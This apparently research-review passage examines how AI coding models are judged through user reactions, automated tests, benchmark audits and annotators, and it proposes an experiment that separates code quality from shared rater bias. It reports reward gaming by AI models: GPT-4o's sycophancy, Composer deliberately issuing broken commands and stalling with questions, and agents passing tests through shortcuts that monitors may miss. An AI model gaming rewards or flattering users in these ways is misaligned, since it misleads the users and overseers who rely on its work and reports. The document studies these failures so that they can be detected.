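The best-known failure involved a chatbot rather than code. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the ratings probably amplified the problem and that several changes together had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users in a trial before the release had seemed to like the new version, so their approval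 did not reveal the fault. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response.

Ratings can also reward habits that accompany satisfaction without causing it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chat model trained to attract "Love" reactions began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which had often earned such reactions before. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the most aggressive training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries. The developers stopped using such signals directly as a reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

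### Accepting and rejecting code

Programming tools have a more natural signal, because developers constantly accept or reject suggested code. Cursor, a code editor, trained its Tab feature directly on these decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

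0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when developers would accept it at least a quarter of the time. The actual reward also depended on the suggestion's size and on possible follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before. Most of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. That is useful in an editor, but Cursor did not report whether the accepted code was correct.

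Optimising for acceptance can also favour trivial code. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters developers keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite problem, producing long completions with too many comments. GitHub says this version was rewarded for quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the excess comments are not evidence that developers were more likely to accept commented code.

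For a related feature that predicts a developer's next edit, GitHub used a large reasoning model to provide the reward and used developers' decisions only to compare finished models before release. Choosing the version that developers accept most often still selects for approval, but much more weakly than adjusting a model after every batch of decisions. Keeping those decisions out of the reward also makes them a partly separate check on it.

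In 2026, Cursor extended its approach to Composer, an agent that can edit files and run commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a system that can turn users' responses into a new version of the model every five hours. In a trial with users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is a better signal than whether someone accepts it at first sight, because faults have time to show. Training would still not penalize a bug that appears only on rare inputs.

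Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards:

- **Broken commands.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, so the failure never counted. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it lost nothing for code it did not write. It began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, and would have edited less and less if Cursor had not changed the reward.

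Both tricks exploited the rules that turned users' behaviour into a number, and neither fooled a developer into approving bad code. Cursor's monitoring could detect the second because the rate of editing fell, but there is no such sign when developers wrongly accept code. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark because they are trying to get work done. This argument is convincing for faults that interrupt the work.

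### Complaints as evidence of correctness

The strongest evidence that users' reactions can improve code comes from *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team collected 125,528 records of senior software engineers at its company using a coding assistant in their daily work. An AI model labelled each reply from the engineers as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous answer. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

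The researchers compared three ways of training on these records. The first imitated all of the assistant's answers equally. The second gave slightly more weight to answers that drew a positive reply from the engineer and slightly less to those that drew a negative one. The third, called Span-KTO, made answers that drew a positive reply more likely and those that drew a negative one less likely, while still imitating the neutral ones. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check repairs of real faults in open-source projects, plain imitation succeeded 54.2% of the time, weighted imitation did one percentage point better, and Span-KTO reached 59.8%. On the company's internal benchmark, Span-KTO scored 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for plain imitation.

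Running the code decided these scores, so the gain can't come only from pleasing the engineers. The likely reason for it is that many of their replies reported what the program did when it ran, rather than giving an opinion of how the code looked. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the complaints, and the examples include engineers pasting in an error message or reporting that a page still displayed wrongly. An annotator who only reads a program and finds it convincing doesn't have this information.

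It is unclear how much of the gain depended on matching each reply to the right answer, because the researchers did not train on shuffled labels. They also reported the best version from each training run, which tends to make the results look better. And the model learned from a fixed set of past conversations, so it had little opportunity to learn which faults the engineers missed. The Qwen Team chose to train directly on the engineers' reactions because it expects that a stronger model would learn to exploit the difference between a reward model's imitation of users and what users really want.

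## Are automated tests a sounder measure than people?

Much of the evidence that people misjudge code comes from comparing their judgments with test results. If the tests are wrong, the comparison can make a good panel look biased or hide a real bias. The panel described earlier approved all 60 correct programs and 10 of the 40 faulty ones, a false approval rate of 25%. If the tests wrongly fail six of the correct programs, the panel seems to have approved 16 of 46 faulty programs, or 35%. If the tests pass every correct program but also pass the 10 faulty programs that the panel approved, the panel seems to have approved none of 30.

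### Tests as a reward

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In training, the model typically writes several programs for a task, and a computer runs each one on the tests, so nobody has to read the code. The reward is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, or sometimes the share of tests passed. Training then makes the programs with above-average rewards more likely.

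In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), Masud, Wasi and colleagues reviewed more than 50 papers on reinforcement learning for software. They recommend test results as the main reward for writing, translating and repairing code when the code can run. They would reserve human or model preferences for secondary goals, and preferably count them only after a program passes its tests. Tests are less useful for completing code fragments that can't run alone, or for finding vulnerabilities, where a reliable test often doesn't exist.

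Some recent systems use no human verdicts on the code. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains coding agents on automatically generated tests, without a reward model. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains an AI judge of agents' work, rewarding it with +1 when its verdict matches the test results and −1 when it doesn't, so the judge will also learn the tests' mistakes. By 2026, tests had largely replaced crowd labels as the reward for functional correctness in published research, except at companies that train on users' reactions.

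Passing tests is still a narrow goal. *RLPF* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail reward doesn't teach a model to prefer the faster of two correct programs. Speed can at least be measured, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that subjective or context-dependent tasks still need human feedback.

A web page can run without errors and still look terrible. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team gave judges a checklist for each page, averaging about 26 items. The checklists made human raters agree more, partly by countering their tendency to prefer impressive-looking pages that didn't work. When AI judges saw only code and screenshots, models in training learned to raise their scores by writing longer code. This did not happen with a judge that based its score on clicking through the page.

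### Wrong programs that pass

SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the original developers, who wrote them to check one particular repair. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether these tests also catch mistakes in other repairs. They collected 11,041 patches (changes to existing code) that passed the benchmark's tests, written by 30 leading AI agents. They then generated tests for the code around each repair, had a model write plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch those.

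Of the 11,041 patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers check the patches. An earlier set of added tests, from *UTBoost* (2025), caught only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. *UTBoost* reports error rates of 15.7% and 28.4%, but only for tasks whose tests it had already found to be weak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two manual or empirical studies of older systems that found rates of 7.8% and 12.75%.

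Stronger tests can also reject correct programs. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details of the original developer's solution. They corrected these tests, and even without the 53 tasks, 1,683 patches failed. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives an example where added tests cut the rate of false passes from 20.3% to 3.0%, but also cut the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.5%. That may be a good trade in training, since Egashira and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones, but it is a worse one when the tests are used to check annotators.

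### Right programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified exists because the original SWE-bench had too many unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and on whether its tests would fail valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if even one of its three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either question. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones, and the benchmark's 500 tasks came from the rest.

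SWE-bench Verified's strict screening rule still let many flawed tasks through. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never named, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

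The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks. That is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

Three developers had reviewed each of those 82 tasks, and none had raised a serious objection. They may have shared a blind spot, or each may have missed the flaws independently. If the discarded tasks were all flawed and the audit found every remaining flaw, about 7% of flawed tasks got past all three developers. Independent reviewers would produce that result if each missed 41% of the flawed tasks, since 0.41 × 0.41 × 0.41 is about 0.07. The later audit had a new kind of evidence, because a strong model's repeated failures showed which tasks to suspect.

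OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Hiding the tests doesn't help much if the solution is public. The company recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 34.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks to be broken, and a review by AI agents and researchers put the figure at 27.4%. The human reviewers were more than twice as likely to say that a task's main problem was tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

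Tests for programming contests have similar flaws. *CodeContests+* (2025) found that in an earlier dataset, CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected at least 90% of the correct programs.

### Would a project accept the code?

A patch can pass fair tests and still be unwanted. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

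To measure the maintainers' inconsistency, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Acceptance was on average 35 percentage points below the test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. Even with the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

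Dividing by 0.68 gives the true share of good patches if maintainers reject 32% of good patches by chance and all bad ones. If they also accept some bad patches, the corrected figure is too high. For example, if 40% of patches are good and maintainers accept 10% of the bad ones, the corrected figure is 49%. The figure could also be too low, since maintainers may have accepted some of the human patches because they recognised them.

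Do the rejections show faults that the tests missed, or the maintainers' taste? METR sorted the reasons into three main groups:

- The patch did not properly solve the problem.
- It broke other code.
- Its code quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could reveal the faults in the first two groups. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found that 36.4% of the patches it judged certainly incorrect had faulty extra changes. The third group is harder to interpret, because a convention may make a project easier to maintain or may only reflect habit.

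The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable. If a rating above 80% counts as a success, the uncorrected gap shrinks from 35 points to 24. About a third of the gap therefore comes from patches that needed only minor fixes, where taste probably matters most. The rest comes from patches that the maintainers thought had more serious shortcomings.

The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, and scikit-learn's two maintainers divided the patches between them. The study therefore can't show whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer. A second reviewer for each patch would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

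Some changes may also have been rejected because the models lacked information. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that whether agents' changes are accepted depends on how well they fit a project's review practices as well as on code quality. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) recommends telling agents which approaches to avoid. The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later ones may do better.

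### Learning to pass without solving the task

A faulty test is wrong in the same way every time, so a model can learn to exploit it, just as it can exploit annotators' shared bias. To measure how much harm this does, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original three or so tests per task or about 100 generated ones, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests.

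The weaker tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward, but the models trained with the weaker and stronger tests scored only 0.2 points apart on new tasks. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. Two other small models gave similar results. This is reassuring about weak tests, but only for small models and short training.

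Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the generated tests. Only 48% were clearly wrong. Many of the others failed because of errors in the generated tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. An early version of the audit put the share of clearly wrong programs at 69% because it allowed for fewer of these causes. Counting every failure as a bug would have greatly overstated the number of real bugs.

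Agents that can run commands and search for information have more ways to pass without doing the work than Wen and colleagues' model, which could only write programs. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for agents that took shortcuts, such as finding an existing fix instead of working one out. It compared ordinary training on test results with training that also penalised shortcuts:

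| Average over three benchmarks | Tests only | Tests and a penalty for shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The first model looks better when judged by tests alone. But the Qwen Team used the same monitor to penalise shortcuts and to count them, so any shortcut the monitor missed would look like a legitimate pass. The team kept updating the monitor during training because new shortcuts could appear as the model improved.

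### What each yardstick can establish

For functional correctness, the most useful order runs from formal proof down to quick votes:

| Yardstick | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The program meets a written specification on every input the specification covers | The specification may be incomplete |
| Hidden tests | A fair test that fails proves a fault, and passing supports correctness on similar inputs | Gaps, unfair tests and leaked solutions |
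| Experts without a time limit | A fault that others can confirm, or a requirement that the tests omit | Cost, shared blind spots and differing tastes |
| Later defects and maintenance cost | The code caused trouble in use or was hard to change | Long delays, and rare bugs may never appear |
| Quick crowd votes | What people notice and prefer at first sight | Hidden bugs and surface cues |

Even a proof depends on people specifying the right thing. If the specification for `common` required only a sorted list without repeats, a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified programs, tests specifications for such gaps by checking whether they rule out deliberately wrong outputs. A proof can also leave out the computer's limits, as Bentley's proof of binary search did.

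Tests should rank second only if someone has audited them. They have an advantage over votes because anyone can rerun a failing test and examine the input, the expected result and the specification. An expert who finds a bug can supply the same evidence, so experts are most useful for checking cases where tests and annotators disagree, and a sample of cases where they agree.

These measures rank differently for other parts of quality. The effort that later changes take is the most direct evidence of how easy code is to maintain, though it also depends on who makes the changes and what they need. The people who will have to work with the code are the best judges of its readability, and neither a proof nor a test can replace them.

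## What experiment would separate quality from shared bias?

Published studies each answer part of the question. Wong and Tan trained models on real crowd labels but did not report how accurate the labels were. Wen and colleagues measured how often people wrongly approve code but trained their model on a simulated reward. The two-stage experiment proposed below combines parts of these and other studies, none of which has run all of it. Stage one compares annotators' labels with known answers. Stage two trains models on the labels and measures what the models learn.

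### Stage one: test the labels

The experiment would use 120 short programming tasks, with three programs for each: one correct, one with a bug that is easy to see and one with a bug that is hard to see. For `common`, the correct program returns the list straight after sorting it. The hard bug is the last line, which turns the list back into a set. An easy bug would be to return the values found in either list instead of both, which shows up on almost any input. Each program would also have a polished version that behaves identically but has comments, longer variable names and an opening description. That makes six programs per task and 720 in all.

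A separate group of people should decide in a pilot which bugs are hard. If we used the same labels to sort the bugs and to measure errors, bugs that people missed by chance would be classified as hard and make shared bias look larger than it is.

Some of the bugs should be a model's own mistakes rather than planted ones. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at detecting faults from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than chance on faults from Wen and colleagues' own model. Planted bugs may also be unrepresentative when people review the code. For half the tasks, the team could therefore take a faulty program that a model wrote and make the smallest repair that fixes it.

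Mokhova and colleagues describe a way to make the polished versions. They took Python programs with few comments, had a model write heavily commented versions, and checked by hand that the style had not otherwise changed. They confirmed the difference by measuring the share of lines that were comments. They also told their experts which program had more comments, which suits a question about taste but would spoil a test of bias. The comments in stage one should come from the task description, so that the correct and faulty versions get the same text and the comments don't reveal which version is correct.

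When Khanbayov and Kurban redrew charts in different styles, switching the plotting software made a model's paired answers disagree 10 percentage points more often. Adding labels to the bars raised disagreement by 4 points, and most other features had almost no effect. The study tested AI models reading charts, so its results don't show how much comments sway people, but such uneven effects are a good reason to vary comments, names and length separately on some of the tasks.

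In their study, a software fault caused every chart to be drawn with the same plotting software. This went unnoticed at first and reversed one of their main comparisons on all three models until they found it. In stage one, the team should run each plain and polished pair on thousands of random inputs to confirm that the outputs match. To catch a similar fault, the team should also check that the text of the two versions differs.

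### Who judges the programs, and how

With 54 annotators, each can judge only one version of each task, and every version still gets nine independent labels. Two-thirds of these programs are faulty, which could make annotators more suspicious than usual, so each also judges 40 unrelated correct programs to make the mix half faulty and half correct. If 27 annotators come from one university course and 27 from a company, the team can check whether people with the same background are more likely to make the same mistakes.

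Annotators get ten minutes per program and may run it, as in Wen and colleagues' study. They work without seeing each other's verdicts and without help from an AI model, because if they all consulted the same model, the experiment would measure which errors that model misses. The ban on AI help needs supervision, since Harvey and colleagues interviewed researchers who had trouble keeping crowdworkers from using language models.

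Annotators who reject a program should point to the faulty line or give an input on which the program fails. Otherwise, someone who rejects a faulty program for the wrong reason counts as having found the bug. Annotators also need a third option for tasks whose descriptions leave the answer open, because agreement on a vague task may reflect a reasonable shared reading of it.

How students are paid affects how far the team can trust their stated confidence. Under Wen and colleagues' scheme, a student who thought a verdict had a 75% chance of being right could expect $7 for claiming certainty and $3.50 for stating 75%. They chose this to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. A payment of $9 × (1 − (c − t)²) would reward honesty, where c is the stated probability that the program is correct and t is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. The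 same student would then expect $7.31 for an honest answer and $6.75 for claiming certainty.

### What to measure

The team mainly measures how the majority's error rate changes as annotators are added. For each kind of bug, it draws random panels of one, three, five and seven from the nine labels and compares their error rates with that of the full panel. Unanimous approvals of faulty programs also help test whether annotators err independently. If annotators independently approved 30% of faulty programs, a majority of nine would approve about 47 of the 480 faulty versions, and the expected number of unanimous approvals would be 0.01. Even two or three unanimous approvals would be strong evidence against independence.

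The next step is to measure the correlation between annotators' errors separately for correct programs, easy bugs and hard bugs. Pooling the three groups would produce a correlation just because some bugs are harder than others, as in the hidden-bug example. Any correlation within a group shows that annotators misjudge the same programs for some other reason.

A retest helps to separate slips from repeated errors. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 reported whether annotators gave the same answer twice. In stage one, each annotator could judge ten programs again two weeks later, with variables renamed to make the programs harder to recognise. Errors that disappear were probably slips, while those that return and that other annotators also make suggest a shared bias. The team should also record the time of each judgement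 to check for the drift that the rater-state account predicts.

The effect of polish is the difference in approval between twin programs that differ only in polish. In the measurement theory that Harvey and colleagues apply to annotation, this comparison is a test of discriminant validity, which checks whether a measurement responds to things it is not supposed to measure. Polish has made people more lenient if it raises approval of both correct and faulty programs, but worse at telling them apart if it raises approval mainly of faulty ones.

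### Honeypots graded by difficulty

Wong and Tan used honeypots to give each annotator a single reliability score. Two researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues warned that known answers systematically miss problems if they don't represent the concept being measured. Stage one has a known answer for every program, so it can give each annotator separate scores for easy and hard bugs. Each score must also include correct programs, or an annotator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The two scores should use different correct programs, so that they don't agree merely because they share data.

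The scores will be noisy even if each is based on 40 faulty and 40 correct programs. If annotators average 85% on correct programs and easy bugs and 50% on hard bugs, and their true scores have a standard deviation of six points, the measured scores would correlate at only about 0.65, even if the abilities to find easy and hard bugs were perfectly correlated. With 54 annotators, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.37. A much lower correlation would mean that performance on easy honeypots does little to predict who can find hard bugs, and weights based on it would be close to arbitrary for hard bugs, where they matter most.

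The team can then apply any merging rule to the recorded labels without collecting new ones, including majority vote, cRLHF's weights and Dawid and Skene's model. Yang and colleagues compared most of the methods in their JABER study this way, so that each received the same judgements. They also set their model's parameters on 16 claims and tested it on 40 others. The team should likewise estimate the weights on half of the tasks and score them on the other half. Stage one would also supply the values JABER needs before anyone can use it with human annotators.

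### What each reading predicts

| Measurement | Labels reflect real quality | Labels reflect shared bias | The standard is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's error as annotators are added | Falls towards zero for all bugs | Levels off at a floor on hard bugs | Votes settle at a steady split |
| Errors of two annotators | Almost unrelated within each kind of bug | Clearly correlated | Differences follow the annotators' aims |
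| Polish at fixed correctness | Hardly changes approval | Raises approval of faulty programs | Changes readability ratings, perhaps in both directions |
| Retest | Many errors disappear | The same errors return | The same opinions return |
| Score on easy honeypots | Predicts accuracy on hard bugs | Predicts it poorly | Means little until the project sets a standard |
| Training on the consensus | Correctness rises along with approval | Approval rises faster than correctness | Approval rises mainly among people with the same aims |

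Crowd feedback probably reflects both quality and shared bias, so the experiment should measure how much bias is shared. Suppose individual annotators approve 30% of programs with hard bugs. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of nine would approve only about 10%. If the majority actually approves 25%, voting has achieved a quarter of the improvement expected with independent errors.

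The team should fix its thresholds before collecting any labels, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do in their annotation audit. They state five predictions in advance, along with the effect sizes that would count as support, and drop any measure that proves unreliable in a first phase. The audit has no results yet, but both practices are worth copying.

### Stage two: test the trained models

Before paying annotators in stage two, the team should check whether 600 programs are enough to teach the model anything. It writes 100 new problems, has one base model produce six programs for each, and scores them all with tests. It then trains some copies of the model on the test results and others on the same results shuffled. If the first group does no better than the second on unseen problems, 600 programs are too few, and paying for crowd labels would be a waste because they could not improve on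 the test results.

Once the test rewards work, nine annotators label each program, an expert with no time limit labels it too, and the team trains the same base model on five kinds of reward:

- **Weighted consensus.** Each label counts according to the annotator's reliability on graded honeypots.
- **Majority vote.** A higher score for the weighted consensus would show that the weights help.
- **Shuffled labels.** The consensus labels change places among programs for the same problem, which keeps the number of approvals but breaks their link with the code.
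- **Untimed experts.** The gap between these models and the consensus models is the price of quick judgements.
- **Tests.** These models show how much the same programs can teach when the reward is accurate.

Everything else stays the same, including the programs and the number of training steps. Each reward needs at least five training runs with different random seeds.

The trained models then write programs for new problems. Hidden tests, audited beforehand, measure whether the programs are correct. New annotators judge the same programs without knowing which model wrote them. Some of these annotators should come from the original pool and others from elsewhere, because approval that rises only in the original pool would suggest biases specific to that pool.

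For example, if training on the consensus raised approval by 12 points and correctness by 3, while training on test rewards raised both by 6, the consensus would have taught the model mostly to write code that looks right. If training on the consensus and on shuffled labels gave the same results on both measures, the content of the labels would have had no detectable influence.

A model has little opportunity to learn what annotators overlook from a fixed set of 600 programs. A null result would therefore be reassuring only about light training. A second round, in which annotators label programs written by the trained models, would be a harder test because those programs may no longer contain visible bugs.

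### How many programs does it take?

Suppose the team wants to tell a false approval rate of 30% from one of 40%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level. The number of incorrect programs needed from each group of models is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues reported would take only about 107.

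The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. If each annotator judges m programs, the required number grows by the design effect

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same annotator. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use this formula for annotators who share working conditions, and note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators. Training runs add another kind of clustering, because all programs from one run share its quirks. The last three rows of the table assume that false approval varies between runs with a standard deviation of three points.

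| Situation | Incorrect programs needed per group |
|---|---|
| Independent judgements, one comparison | 353 |
| Four planned comparisons, with a stricter threshold for each | 502 |
| 20 programs per annotator, ρ = 0.05 | 688 |
| 20 programs per annotator, ρ = 0.10 | 1,024 |
| Five training runs per reward | 492 |
| Two training runs per reward | about 1,200 |
| One training run per reward | No number is enough |

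The team can avoid most of the clustering by annotator if each annotator judges the same number of programs from every group, because a lenient annotator's leniency then cancels in the comparison. No similar design removes clustering by training run, so when there are only one or two runs, adding runs helps more than adding programs. A sensible minimum is about 500 incorrect programs per group, or more if several of these complications apply together.

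A fair comparison of false approval takes more problems than this suggests. If the team counts only problems that both models get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, and those make up 40% of the total, it needs about 1,250 problems to get 500 shared failures.

Stage one needs fewer programs because it compares two versions of the same program. If polish affects all programs alike, about 40 pairs with nine labels on each version would be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40%. The design uses more, with 120 pairs containing hard bugs and 120 containing easy ones, in case polish works better on some programs than on others.

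### What it would cost

Human time is the main expense. The table's estimates are ten minutes for a quick verdict and 50 for an expert's, about as long as OpenAI's contractors took to review an answer in the CriticGPT study.

| Work | Verdicts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one, with extra correct programs and retests | 9,180 | 1,530 |
| Quick labels for training | 5,400 | 900 |
| Expert labels for training | 600 | 500 |
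| Final judging of the base model and five groups of trained models | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 21,180 | 3,930 |

At an assumed $40 an hour, this comes to almost $160,000. Wen and colleagues' whole study took 150 hours of human work. A smaller group could run only stage one, which is enough to determine whether the labels share errors, and leave the training to others.

This experiment should need less computing power than Chandna and colleagues used. They needed eight A100 processors for about three days per run, but their model had to read long stories. Wong and Tan used two A100s and adjusted only a small set of added weights, which is enough for short programs.

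### Cut-off prompts and leaked tests

Small technical faults can ruin the second stage. Chandna and colleagues found the cut-off problem descriptions in Wen and colleagues' code by adding a marker to the end of every description, applying the length limit and looking for the marker. Any team can copy this simple check. They also checked how many reference solutions fitted within the output limit. Wong and Tan limited programs to 128 tokens, or roughly a dozen lines, which is too short for many LeetCode solutions. Annotators may have been rating incomplete programs, and a model cannot learn to finish a program that the software always cuts off.

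The starting model needs checking as well. In the story experiment, Chandna and colleagues found that the published model answered "B" in 88.5% of cases before any reinforcement learning. Someone who looked only at the trained model would have attributed this pattern to the reward.

Leaks between training and evaluation can make a model look better than it is, so the tests that supply rewards must differ from the hidden tests, and no problem should appear in both training and evaluation. Wong and Tan chose their problems by hand to avoid overlap with the benchmarks, but the base models could still have been trained on the benchmarks' published solutions. Newly written problems are safer if the team keeps the solutions and hidden tests offline until the experiment ends.

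### Readability needs a standard first

The same design cannot yet be applied to readability, because there is no known answer to check the labels against. Harvey and colleagues use a scheme from measurement theory in which a team must define a concept before building an instrument to measure it. "Could a second-year student explain what each function does?" is much closer to a definition than "Is this readable?"

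One group of annotators could rate pairs of working programs with only the word "readable" as guidance, and another could rate the same pairs using the written standard. If the second group agrees much more closely than both the first group and Mokhova and colleagues' experts, who weren't told what project or reader the code was for, then much of the disagreement came from different aims. If it doesn't, a retest can show whether the annotators hold firm opinions or are partly guessing.

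Even if the ratings agree closely, the team would need an outside check, such as giving the programs to actual second-year students and counting how many functions they explain correctly.
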